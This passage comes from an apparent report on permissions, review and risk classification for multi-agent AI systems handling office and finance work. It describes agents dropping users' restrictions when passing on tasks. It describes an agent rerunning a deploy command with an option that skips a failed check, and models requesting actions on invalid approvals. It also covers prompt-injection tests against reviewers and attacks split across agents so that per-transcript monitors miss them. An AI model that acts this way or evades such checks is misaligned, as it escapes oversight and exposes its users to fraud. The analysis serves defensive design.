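They then compared a system built on the algebra with one that used only job roles and lists of permitted tools. Of 1,936 events in their own test workload, 842 broke a policy. The algebra-based system intervened in 94.8 percent of these and the simpler system in 67.1 percent. The algebra-based system's interventions were 619 denials, 121 requests for approval and 58 orders to save work before continuing, so it denied 74 percent of the violations outright. It is unknown how many of the 121 requests a person would have refused. The other 44 violations went through, mostly because a label was missing or wrong. The system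 did worst on attempts to break out of a sandbox or reach the network, where 9 of 43 succeeded.

The stricter system also interfered with 4.2 percent of harmless events, up from 2.1 percent, and completed 86.9 percent of tasks, down from 90.7 percent. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for a finance department. But Tripathi and colleagues wrote both the rules and the test cases, so a company with messier records should expect more misses.

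### Who should do the narrowing

Language models are bad at deciding how much permission to grant at each hand-off. Xu and colleagues tested this with 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparatory work but withholds permission for some actions, for example "prepare the vendor payments, but issue nothing before I approve." No attacker was involved, and the only temptation was that the tools for finishing the job were available alongside the tools for preparing it.

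Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks. Teams in which supervisors passed work down to other agents did so in 11.7 percent, and in 19.8 percent when there were three levels of supervisors. The teams also completed about 97 percent of tasks, compared with 86 percent for single agents, so a company that measures only completion would choose the teams. Most of the lost user restrictions disappeared at the first hand-off, when the lead agent put the task into its own words.

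The worst results came from a strong model leading weak ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol supervised workers running GPT-5.4 Nano, the team took reserved actions in 24.9 percent of tasks, compared with 1.0 percent for all-Sol teams and about 9 percent for all-Nano teams. Sol often leaves out the restriction when it briefs its workers. Sol workers usually avoid the reserved actions anyway, but Nano workers follow the brief as given. Cost routers encourage this arrangement, and testing each model alone would not have revealed the problem.

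Xu and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, each agent narrowed the permissions before passing them on. No reserved action got through, but the agents narrowed the permissions far too much because they couldn't foresee what the next agent would need. The system blocked up to 54.5 percent of the calls that the tasks required, and completion fell by up to 36.3 percentage points. In the second, a separate agent read the user's original request once and listed the tools it allowed in a record the team couldn't change. The system then checked every call against that record. This reduced but didn't eliminate reserved actions with every combination of models, and it lowered completion by only 1.6 percentage points on average. The tests automatically approved every request for confirmation, so a careful user might have stopped some of the remaining reserved actions.

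Shrinking permissions is still sound, but a program should do it, using fixed grants for each kind of subtask, so that the payment agent doesn't have to improvise a policy for its helper. Checking calls against the original request catches those that the fixed grants allow but the user didn't want. This check depends on the user having stated the limit, as every user in these tasks did. Even a perfect record of the request would have helped little in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where the request usually didn't state the limit.

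### What models request and what tools carry out

A tool can also require proof of approval before it acts, whatever the agents have told each other. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the power to deliver a message, the power to authorise an action and the power to carry it out. Its example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. One agent may pass on a signed approval without having the right to sign, and another may request the payment without being able to make the tool accept it.

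In one experiment, they gave four models 48 tasks, some with invalid proofs of approval. The tool checked each proof for the right signers, the right action and a current date. With an invalid proof, the models still requested the action this often:

| Model | Requested | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

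The last column follows from the tool's design, since it rejects invalid proofs. The middle column is more useful because it shows how much damage two of the models would have done without the check. An owner who looks only at completed actions would rate all four models the same. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the true record, and it always chose a safe next step, such as asking for confirmation. Little work may therefore be lost when a refusal comes with the missing facts.

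A valid proof can still support a lie. Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid proof of a false claim:

$$\kappa_A(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

$\mathcal{Q}_x$ contains every group of signers that can authorise action *x*. The cut is one if a single signature is enough and two if the rule requires two out of three. In a separate test, Llama never requested the action on a false claim when the attacker controlled too few signers. When the attacker controlled enough, Llama requested it every time and the tool carried it out. Two other models failed the pilot's behavioural checks, so this is evidence about one selected model on artificial tasks. The logic holds regardless of these results. The finance director's signature proves that she approved the new account number, but she may have believed the same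 forged email as everyone else.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the route a message took between agents. When its final wording stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the results changed much more. In one setting, a different route lowered the rate of wrongful actions by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and raised it by 7 for Llama. Together with the restrictions lost in *MasDrift*, this suggests that a planner should pass on the user's limits word for word.

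### Run, block or ask

Permissions can't prevent every harmful action, because many use tools that the agent needs. A coding agent, for instance, must be able to delete files. OpenAI lets Codex connect to expected destinations, blocks known unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The same approach can apply to other actions. In both Codex and Claude Code, another model can now give most of these approvals.

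| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Whatever the sandbox and the owner's rules allow | Reading and searching, edits in the project folder, whatever narrow user rules allow |
| Goes to the reviewing model | Blocked network requests, edits outside permitted folders, new websites, tools marked as needing approval | Most shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents, edits outside the project |
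| The reviewer sees | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their output | User messages and tool calls |
| Gives up after | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session |

After a denial, Codex and Claude Code don't immediately ask a person. They give the agent the reason and tell it to find a safer way without working around the block. In the OpenAI snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven. Four of those ended with a safer alternative and three with a question to the user. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. When the agent reaches the limit on denials, Codex ends the turn, while Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or shuts down if no user is present.

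Users can overrule a denial, within limits. According to OpenAI, an override in Codex allows one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users permit it. Claude Code's reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The companies' other error rates vary with the test as much as those in the earlier comparison of permission checkers. Codex's reviewer caught 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2 percent when the test also included deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block. Claude Code's reviewer missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Apollo Research,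 a safety company, then attacked it for two weeks. The reviewer missed 12 percent of Apollo's attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more information about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public when it judges an upload.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 prompt injections, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap comes from the models, since the rates without any reviewer were 0.09 percent for the Claude models and 19.03 percent for Sol. OpenAI's reviewer stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but Anthropic's had almost none to stop, so the test provides little evidence about how the two reviewers compare. The attacks had also been tuned against an older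 Claude model, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon afterwards.

Reviewing single actions will miss some harm even with better models. Codex's Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it doesn't catch harm done inside. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could stay inside the sandbox or make a request that looks innocent. They don't present Auto-review as protection against such a model.

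### The person at the end

A person can add information and authority that no reviewing model has. The accountant can phone the supplier, and the user can explain what they meant by "clean up the old branches". A person with the right authority can also permit something that nobody had permitted before.

Claude Code users accept 97 percent of permission prompts, though that alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern harmless commands. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides stronger evidence. The reviewing model blocked 800 planted commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the model had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of planted commands stopped from 89.0 percent with the model alone to 89.6 percent. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the gap may be smaller in real work, but a distracted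 person is still a weak second check.

Evidence from real sessions is consistent with this, but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

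Lack of context makes the prompts harder to judge. A command such as `git reset --hard` looks the same whether the programmer has saved everything, in which case it is harmless, or has unsaved work that it will destroy. Anthropic now shows its reviewing model the state of the repository before such a command runs, and a human reviewer needs that information just as much. People also do better when they review a whole plan instead of a single command. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan shows what the agent is trying to do, and users see far fewer plans than commands.

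### Five hours of review

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, the system escalates 5 percent of them to a person, and each takes three minutes:

$$2{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 3 = 300 \text{ minutes} = 5 \text{ hours}.$$

Reviewing 100 actions at three minutes each takes five hours, which is most of one employee's working day. If the escalation rate doubles, the company needs a second employee. The reviewer would also make those 100 decisions in a row, and Anthropic's testers became less accurate as they went, catching about 17 percent of dangerous actions at first and 5 percent after 50 prompts. At those rates, a reviewer would catch at most one dangerous action in nine over the day. A real reviewer might do better, since most prompts get less than three minutes of attention, but the company shouldn't count on that.

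The same five hours would cover 30 checks of ten minutes each. Suppose one in 100 changes of bank details is fraudulent and each fraud would cost 48,000 euros. A ten-minute phone call that catches nearly every fraud then saves about 480 euros on average, or 48 euros a minute. A three-minute check of a routine command with a one in 1,000 chance of doing 500 euros' worth of damage saves about 50 cents on average, or 17 cents a minute. The company should rank escalations by the expected savings per minute of review and work down the list until the time runs out.

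New bank details, large payments and confidential files being sent to outsiders would come near the top of the list, because the damage is large and hard to reverse. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, so deleting a live database belongs there too. Cases of doubtful consent also belong on the list, since the user can often settle in one sentence what the reviewing model can only guess. Comparing two account numbers doesn't, because a program does it better. If a harmless command keeps coming up, the owner should write a narrow rule for it, such as allowing a particular test program to run. Anything left when the five hours are over should stay blocked until the next day.

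## How risk classification can be gamed

The accountant spends those five hours on tasks the system has classified as risky, so anyone who can get a payment classified as lower risk avoids the accountant's review. A low error rate on ordinary work offers little protection, because people who profit from a particular error will look for it.

### Who gains from a wrong risk class

In the supplier job, five parties can influence the risk class of the payment:

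| Party | What it can influence | What it gains from a lower class | What it gains from a higher class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | How the request describes the task | The payment goes out today | Somebody else takes the blame |
| The planner | The wording of each subtask | The job gets finished | A better executor does the work |
| The executor | Its account of what it can do and has done | It qualifies for the work | A competitor loses the work |
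| The author of the email | Every word in the email | The fraud passes unchecked | Reviewers waste time on false alarms |
| The operator | Rules and thresholds | Fewer checks to pay for | Fewer incidents to answer for |

An employee can understate a task's risk without lying. Someone who wants to go home may call a new account number "a small correction to the supplier record" and believe it. Other requesters lie, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated ones make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

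A planner trained to finish jobs can have a similar bias without any motive in the human sense. In the *MasDrift* tests, lead agents often dropped the user's restrictions when they rephrased a task, and a classifier given only the new wording can't detect the omission.

For executors, Tomašev and colleagues point to the principal-agent problem, in which someone who works on another's behalf may withhold information or follow their own aims. They doubt that most current agents have hidden aims, but agents can also exploit loopholes in the goals their developers set. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. An outside agent that charges per job has a clearer reason to prefer low risk classes, because they let it qualify for more work and build its reputation on easy tasks.

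The operator pays for caution in money and delay, while the fraud that a check prevents is invisible. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic. In August 2026 the company stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the computing its checker uses, which removes one reason to switch the checker off. (A provider that bills for blocked requests has the opposite interest.)

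Getting harmless items classified as risky can be just as useful to an attacker. If a thief sends the company 100 harmless emails that look suspicious, the accountant's queue doubles, and the accountant has grown less careful by the time the forged invoice arrives, as Anthropic's testers did over a long session. A supplier could also report a rival's invoices as suspicious, so that they wait a day for the accountant while its own go through within a minute.

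### Features that are costly to fake

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game with two players. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant, who knows the rule, can then change what the Jury sees, at a cost. In the paper's school admissions example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school admitted children on that basis, parents could fill the attic with unread books.

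Rejection is worth −1 to the Contestant and acceptance +1, so a rejected Contestant with features *x* will change them to acceptable features *y* only if the cost *c* is below the difference:

$$c(x, y) < 2.$$

Applicants gain by faking when it costs them less money than acceptance is worth. The Jury can allow for this by raising the bar. Suppose the Jury is a school that wants families with at least 100 books, admission is worth 2,000 euros to parents, and books cost 10 euros each. If the school asks for 299 books, a family with 100 buys 199 more and gets in. A family with 99 would have to spend the full 2,000 euros, so it has nothing to gain. The rule sorts families correctly again, but a family that met the original standard now has to spend 1,990 euros on books it needs only for admission. Similarly, a company that demands more paperwork from every supplier creates extra work for the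 honest ones.

Choosing a better feature avoids some of that waste. Suppose a company receives 1,000 notices that a supplier's bank details have changed, each supplier is owed 4,000 euros, and 10 of the notices come from thieves. The company could let a change skip the accountant's review if the sender ticks a box marked "new account at the same bank", which is a declared attribute, or if the bank confirms that the account is in the supplier's registered name, which is a verified one. Based on past cases, 600 of the 990 honest suppliers would pass either test. A thief can tick the box for free, but opening an account in another firm's name takes forged papers that cost, say, 5,000 euros, which is more than the bill is worth.

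| Attribute | Cost of faking | Frauds that pass before thieves know the rule | Frauds that pass afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared: same bank | Nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Verified: supplier's name | 5,000 euros | 2 | 2 |

A classifier trained on the past cases would use the declared attribute, because using it let through one fraud instead of two. Once thieves know the rule, the accountant reviews 390 changes, all of them honest. With the verified attribute, the accountant reviews 398 changes, 8 of them fraudulent.

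The verified attribute works here because the forged papers cost more than the 4,000 euros they would bring in. For a bill of 48,000 euros, forging them would be profitable, and all 10 thieves could pass the check. So the company could rely on the name check for bills under 5,000 euros but would need the phone call for larger ones.

Some features are hard to fake because the attack depends on them. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can reword a message easily, but if the message links to malware, removing the link defeats its purpose. In invoice fraud, the thief can reword the rest of the email, but the account number has to be for an account that the thief controls.

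On the spam data, their method did better than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimated costs were somewhat wrong. This result comes from one dataset, and the researchers had to assume the costs. They also prove that finding even an approximately best rule is computationally hard for arbitrary patterns of cost. Secrecy isn't a reliable alternative, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from which requests pass.

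### How officials label government secrets

Officials who classify government documents have a task much like the planner's. They estimate, often in a hurry, how much harm could follow if a text reached the wrong people. Under US rules, they are not supposed to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to, but they have an incentive to classify it anyway. *A Proposal to Reduce Government* (2015), an article on overclassification, explains that officials are likely to be criticised for failing to protect sensitive information and unlikely to be criticised for protecting too much. Courthouse News reported that Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, told a House committee, "Every incentive is to classify."

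CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from the council of US inspectors general, covers reviews of 13 agencies in 2013 and 2016. The inspectors found no agency that rewarded accurate classification labels, and they reported no sanctions for inappropriate ones. At the Energy Department in 2016, inspectors checked 232 documents and emails. None had critical errors, such as a label that was too low, but 17 had major errors, such as a label that was too high. At the Defense Department, 23 of 220 classified documents were misclassified or overclassified. Inspectors found one overclassified document out of 34 at the State Department and none out of 21 at the US Agency for International Development.

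These rates are lower than the complaints suggest. They are also a poor measure of underclassification, because a sample of classified documents can't include a secret that nobody labelled. More recent figures are inconclusive. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) found errors in 34 percent of 161 documents, but the most common one was a missing list of sources. The office's director still calls overclassification a longstanding, systemic issue, presumably based on more than that sample.

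Some overclassification comes from copying labels. The State Department official whose document was overclassified had copied the label from an earlier telegram, although the new one contained nothing secret. Inspectors at the Transportation Department warned that because a paragraph takes the label of its most secret part, someone quoting a harmless sentence from it may copy that label. Similarly, if subtasks inherit the risk class of a high-risk job, even looking up the supplier's postcode is classed as high-risk.

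Having too many levels makes this worse. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* observes that classifiers often can't tell Confidential from Secret and choose the higher label, though both require similar protection. The board recommended reducing the three levels to two. For a router, a risk class is worth having only if it changes the executor or the constraints.

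People also avoid protections that get in their way, so a cautious classification can end up reducing protection. Defense Department policy forbids staff to use outside messaging services for convenience. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) describes staff who used unauthorised video applications and their own laptops while working from home during the pandemic, because parts of the department weren't ready for remote work. Of the 48 recommendations in the seven earlier reports it reviewed, 22 were still open. The information may have been labelled correctly, but labels offer no protection when staff use systems that don't check them.

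The government evidence suggests that labellers avoid the mistake they would be blamed for. Officials fear leaks, so they classify information too high. A planner whose developers reward it for finishing jobs would rate the risk of subtasks too low. The makers of a safety classifier fear disasters, and Anthropic blocked almost all biology when it released Fable 5. But Anthropic, unlike a secrecy office, has customers who can leave. They complained, and it narrowed the classifier within two months.

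An owner might try to make a machine classifier cautious by penalising misses more heavily than false alarms during training. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) found that this can backfire. In both applications it studied, training the classifier without the unequal penalties and adjusting its predictions afterwards worked better. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues' experiments with prompts suggested the same.

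### Recorded facts and independent labels

Claude Code's checker judges what the agent does and ignores how the agent explains it. A payment system can do the same by taking the amount, the payee and the date the account number last changed from the company's own logs. A tool developer's description of the tool is weaker evidence. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, developers can mark a tool as read-only or non-destructive. These marks are only hints, and an agent's software must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If a tool is unmarked, the software assumes that it makes changes and that they may be destructive. A developer could therefore gain by marking a tool falsely, though not by leaving it unmarked, so the company should keep its own list of what each tool does.

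Logs are more work to maintain than a text box, and they don't record purpose. A supplier that really has changed banks looks the same in them as a thief, so relying on logs alone produces more false positives. Accurate logs can also mislead. If the thief got a false account number into the supplier record last week, today's payment will match the record. The amount is little help either if someone has split the bill to stay under the limit.

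The company should also not let anyone set a risk class that they benefit from. A separate labeller could set the class instead of the planner, using the employee's original request and the proposed tool call but not the planner's summary. This requires an extra model call for each subtask. The labeller should be accountable for rating risk too high as well as too low, because a finance department that is accountable only for fraud will overrate risk, just as officials who are accountable only for leaks overclassify documents. A labeller that is a copy of the planner will share its mistakes.

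### Random audits of low-risk work

Auditing a random share of the tasks classified as low-risk discourages lying about their risk. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such audits to the game between Jury and Contestant. In its example, an applicant can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6, inflate an income for 0.3, or misreport assets for 0.2. An applicant caught faking ends up 2 units worse off than one who is accepted. A 5 percent chance of detection therefore adds 0.1 to the expected cost of each fake, and misreporting assets is still the lowest-cost option at 0.3. A 40 percent chance adds 0.8, which raises the cost of the two fakes to 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential honestly.

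In general, an audit deters a fake if

$$p\,\Delta \ge D,$$

where *p* is the chance of detection, Δ is the difference between being accepted and being caught, and *D* is what the fake gains over the best honest option. A feature that is informative but easy to fake can therefore be useful again once the company audits it.

Suppose an outside agent gains 30 euros by describing a risky job as routine, and forfeits that gain and a deposit of 570 euros if an audit exposes it. Δ is then 600 euros, and auditing 5 percent of its jobs is enough, since 5 percent of 600 is 30. The same audit rate is nearly useless against the thief. A forged email might cost 500 euros to prepare and bring in 48,000, and if the company catches the attempt but can't find the thief, the thief loses only the expected payment. *D* is 47,500 euros and Δ is 48,000, so the company would have to catch about 99 percent of attempts.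 Audits deter executors and employees who have something to lose, but large payments to new accounts still need a check every time.

Audits are also bad at finding rare errors. The Information Security Oversight Office aims to review about 1 percent of the documents that an agency classifies because they draw on already classified information. If 5 of 10,000 tasks labeled low-risk are dangerous, a 1 percent sample has a 95 percent chance of missing all of them. Audits are better at catching repeated errors. At the same rate, an agent that misdescribes 100 tasks has a 63 percent chance of having at least one of them audited.

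Reviewers' time limits how many actions a company can audit. In the earlier example, the system escalated 100 of 2,000 daily actions and used up the accountant's five hours. Auditing 5 percent of the other 1,900 at three minutes each would take another 4 hours and 45 minutes. The company could instead audit 1 percent, which takes 57 minutes, and raise the agent's total loss to 3,000 euros. The agent would have just as much reason to be honest, but if an auditor wrongly accused an honest agent, that agent would lose five times as much.

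Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsh penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks. They also find that, because audits can lead to false accusations, welfare is highest when audits are just frequent enough to deter gaming. If some agents have less to lose than others, the best uniform audit rate may leave a few of them still cheating, so occasional misdescriptions don't necessarily mean that the audits have failed.

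### Who may change a label, and how often

Raising a risk class usually wastes some time, while lowering one can lose money permanently, which is a reason to let any participant raise a class but only a few people lower it. For example, the reader model could flag an odd email, and only the accountant could clear it. Agents may not use this power much without encouragement. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions an agent carries out without scrutiny as long as they break no fixed rule. They warn that agents inclined to please may hesitate to challenge a request, and they want agents to question instructions that are permitted but doubtful in context.

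The drawback is that risk labels drift upward, as they do in government, and a rival or a thief can send false alarms to overwhelm the few people allowed to lower them. One remedy is to let a raised label lapse after a day unless someone with authority confirms it, but a thief may then wait for it to expire. A block on new bank details should therefore stay until the accountant has called to verify them. The company can also track who raises false alarms and stop giving priority to those who do it often, although strangers can avoid this by changing their names.

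Government employees can formally challenge a label they think is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reports hundreds of challenges in a year, mostly in a few agencies, and 8 percent of them succeeded. That could mean most of the disputed labels were right or that agencies side with their own classifiers. Paying people to challenge labels might bring in more cases, but the federation's *IG Says Homeland Security Secrecy Program is in Good Shape* reports that 90 of 100 officials interviewed at Homeland Security expected needless challenges made for the reward. The federation calls this speculation and would rather test it. The Public Interest Declassification Board proposed a "safe harbor" for officials who choose a lower label in good faith after a careful risk assessment. An accountant who may lower a risk class needs similar protection, or will approve nothing that could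 later look bad, though the protection also covers careless approvals that are well documented.

Someone whose request is refused can reword it and try again, and each attempt reveals a little more about what is allowed. The limit on denials in a Claude Code session also slows this probing. A company could count denials by person and by payment instead of by session, so that starting a new session doesn't reset the count. It could also send the third version of the same request to the accountant, however it is worded.

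Strict retry limits and vaguer reasons for denials also burden honest users. Anthropic considers its checker's false positives tolerable because each usually requires only one retry. Under strict limits, more of them would stop a job instead of briefly delaying it, and vaguer reasons leave honest agents with less information about what to change. A determined thief who can buy the same office agent may avoid the company's counter entirely by practising on their own copy.

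## Danger spread across harmless-looking subtasks

Subtasks can together cause harm that none of them would cause alone, even if everyone describes their tasks honestly and every risk class is correct. For example, changing a supplier's bank details and paying an invoice are both routine office work, but invoice fraud usually consists of doing the first and then the second.

### When it is safe to judge the parts separately

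Suppose a router lets every subtask through whose risk is below some limit. For a job made up of subtasks $s_1$ to $s_n$, with *R* for risk, this keeps the whole job below the limit only if

$$R(s_1, \dots, s_n) \le \max_i R(s_i).$$

Assessing subtasks separately is safe only if the whole job is no riskier than its riskiest part. Looking up ten postcodes meets this condition, but making several payments does not, because the amounts add up. Suppose a company lets an agent pay up to 10,000 euros without approval. An invoice for 48,000 euros would exceed the limit, but the agent could pay the same amount in five payments of 9,600 euros. Applying the limit to the running total would block the second payment, which would bring the total to 19,200 euros, so the company would lose at most 9,600 euros.

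Changing a supplier's bank details loses no money by itself, and paying 48,000 euros to the account in an unaltered record is safe. Adding up the two risks therefore gives almost zero, but the two actions together can lose all 48,000 euros. A checker can catch this only if it treats a new account number followed by a payment to the same supplier as dangerous.

No general method can find all such combinations. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that agents which are safe alone can be unsafe as a group, and that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run something equivalent to a given dangerous program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but it is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows how to solve such problems efficiently. Designers can only look for combinations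 they have thought of and restrict what agents can combine.

### Why labels miss it

The join of a set of labels is the lowest label that covers them all, so the join of any number of unclassified items is unclassified. Anyone who labels a job by joining the labels of its parts assumes, without checking, that if every part is below some level, the whole is too.

Designers can partly solve the problem with compartments. If new account numbers are labelled with one compartment and payment orders with another, the join of their labels contains both, and a rule can forbid that combination. But someone has to foresee it, and compartments don't catch repetition, because five payments with the same label have the same join as one.

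Kravchenko and colleagues therefore keep a log next to the labels in APPA. The system records the effect of each successful tool call, and nobody can remove the entry. A rule can then require that a particular effect is, or isn't, already in the log. Each branch of the agent has its own label, but all branches share the log, so a change to the supplier record in one branch can block a payment in another. Once a forbidden effect is in the log, the agent can't unblock the payment itself, and an authorised person or program has to approve that one call. A separate program that the owner registers tracks spending totals, because the operations on labels can't add up amounts.

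### Aggregation and inference in databases

Database researchers, including Dorothy Denning and Teresa Lunt, worked on this problem long before there were agents. *Double Blind Comparisons* (2011) dates the first descriptions to 1982 at the latest. Early researchers worried that an uncleared user of a multilevel database could combine several unclassified answers and learn something classified.

*Double Blind Comparisons using Groups with Infeasible Inversion* (2011) quotes the US National Computer Security Center's definitions of two problems. In the aggregation problem, a collection needs a higher security level than any item in it. For example, what a company pays one supplier may be of little interest, but a competitor who knew what it pays all its suppliers would know what its products cost to make. In the inference problem, a user works out a secret from data they are allowed to see.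 Suppose a personnel database gives salary totals only for groups of five or more. A user asks for the combined salary of the ten people in finance, which is 560,000 euros, and then for that of the nine who aren't head of the department, which is 450,000. Both queries are allowed, but subtracting one total from the other reveals that the head earns 110,000 euros.

Comparing each query with earlier ones or adding random noise to the totals can protect a database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that neither method transfers directly to agents, which collect many kinds of output and reason about them in ordinary language. Agents also make the problem worse because people want them to combine sources. An assistant with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of these sources discloses on its own.

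*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that a neural network combines the information in a way nobody has specified. The agent may also discover sources while it works, and the person who receives the answer may not know which sources contributed to it. The paper cites an experiment in which agents linked anonymised interviews to named people using only permitted web searches. It considers the general problem unsolved.

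### The Chinese Wall

In finance, the law bars an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans from advising its competitor. Brewer and Nash turned this rule into a formal model in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). The firm groups its files by client and puts competing clients into a conflict class. A new analyst may open any client's files. Once she has opened Oil Company A's, she can still open Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's. Her access depends on what she has already opened, so the computer has to record it. The model uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each file.

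Brewer and Nash argued that the Bell–LaPadula model can't express the Chinese Wall policy. With three conflict classes of three companies each, an administrator could assign each analyst one of the 27 permitted combinations in advance. But if a colleague falls ill and an analyst has to cover a different bank, her clearance doesn't show whether she has already read the files of the bank she was assigned. Clearing her for every company would restore her free choice but remove the wall. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) responded with a way to build the walls from a lattice. Either way, the system has to track what each user has seen.

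The model also has to keep that history for the right party. Brewer and Nash warn against keeping a separate history for each combination of user and program, because a user could then open both oil companies' files by using two programs. Similarly, if a planner's two subagents have separate histories, each may read a different competitor's quote, and the planner receives both.

A wall has to restrict writing as well as reading, or an analyst could copy Oil Company A's figures into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works for Oil Company B might read them. Brewer and Nash exempt information disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from, and they assume that this is possible. The policy is hard for a firm of people to staff, since it needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. Agents almost remove this difficulty, because a company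 can start a fresh one for each supplier.

### Separation of duties

Clark and Wilson argued in 1987 that businesses worry more about wrong data than about leaked data, and that a lattice isn't enough to keep data correct. One mechanism businesses use instead is separation of function, which *Commercial Security* describes as not letting one person carry out certain functions, or sequences of functions, alone.

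A strict version gives each clerk a fixed role. A more flexible one lets a clerk prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long as she never issues a cheque for a voucher she prepared. The flexible version again depends on history. Nash and Poland give a commercial example of such a policy that is efficient in practice but that the Defense Department's mechanisms can't implement by themselves.

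In the supplier job, the rule would bar whoever changed the bank details from paying that supplier. A thief would then have to deceive two executors. This gives more protection if the second is the accountant, who can check the details by phone, than if it is a copy of the first, which the same deception could fool.

### Lists of forbidden combinations

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies these ideas to agents. The owner lists pairs of actions that must not both occur in one session, such as reading confidential documents and sending messages to outsiders. A gateway outside the model records every action it permits and blocks any action that would complete a pair. The list can also include longer sequences to catch detours, such as copying a confidential file into another document before sending it.

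Muruaga proves that if every harmful outcome requires at least one listed pair, no series of permitted actions can produce one. In 544 data-theft cases from a public benchmark, the full list stopped every theft, but 39.9 percent succeeded when one pair was missing. The list for each kind of work is short, with three to nine pairs and up to eight longer sequences. The gateway also obstructs honest tasks, reducing the share completed on AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve actions blocked only for lack of approval.

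*ToolGuardian* (2026) reports a similar experience with another rule-based system. Checking single actions was easy. When the developers removed the rules about combinations of actions, the system still judged single actions correctly but let dangerous combinations through. Writing the policy and its exceptions was a greater burden than running the checks.

The supplier company might start by forbidding the pair "change bank details" and "pay". But Muruaga's pairs refer to types of action, so correcting one supplier's account number would block payments to all the others for the rest of the session. The company could define a separate type for each supplier, but it would then have more rules to maintain. Pairs are also allowed when the user's stated purpose explicitly authorises them. If the thief's email persuades the employee to ask the agent to "update their details and pay the invoice",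 the rule no longer blocks the payment. Longer sequences have no such exception, so the company would do better to forbid the sequence of reading an outside email, changing bank details and then paying, and to leave such cases to the accountant.

Checking pairs doesn't catch five payments of the same type. For those, Muruaga uses budgets that count harm cumulatively, and a subagent inherits what its parent has already used. But pairs, sequences and budgets all cover only one session. If the bank details change in one session on Monday and the invoice arrives in another on Thursday, the gateway starts Thursday's session with no record of the change. In Muruaga's tests, an attack split between sessions succeeded, as expected from the design.

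### What the executor doesn't know

Giving each executor only the information its subtask requires keeps contracts confidential and stops injected text from spreading, but it also hides the purpose of the job from the executor. For example, a payment agent might see only a payee and an amount, both of which look correct, while a reviewer with the whole file would notice that the account number was entered three minutes earlier.

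In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that read one agent's transcript at a time, using exercises from hacking contests as a stand-in for real attacks. The monitor caught nearly every attempt, at modest false positive rates, when all the fragments of an exercise were in one transcript. It caught only about 20 percent when each fragment went to an agent that knew nothing of the others. A router that tells each executor only about its own subtask creates the same kind of transcript, even if it does so for legitimate reasons, and the executors can't object to a job whose purpose they don't know.

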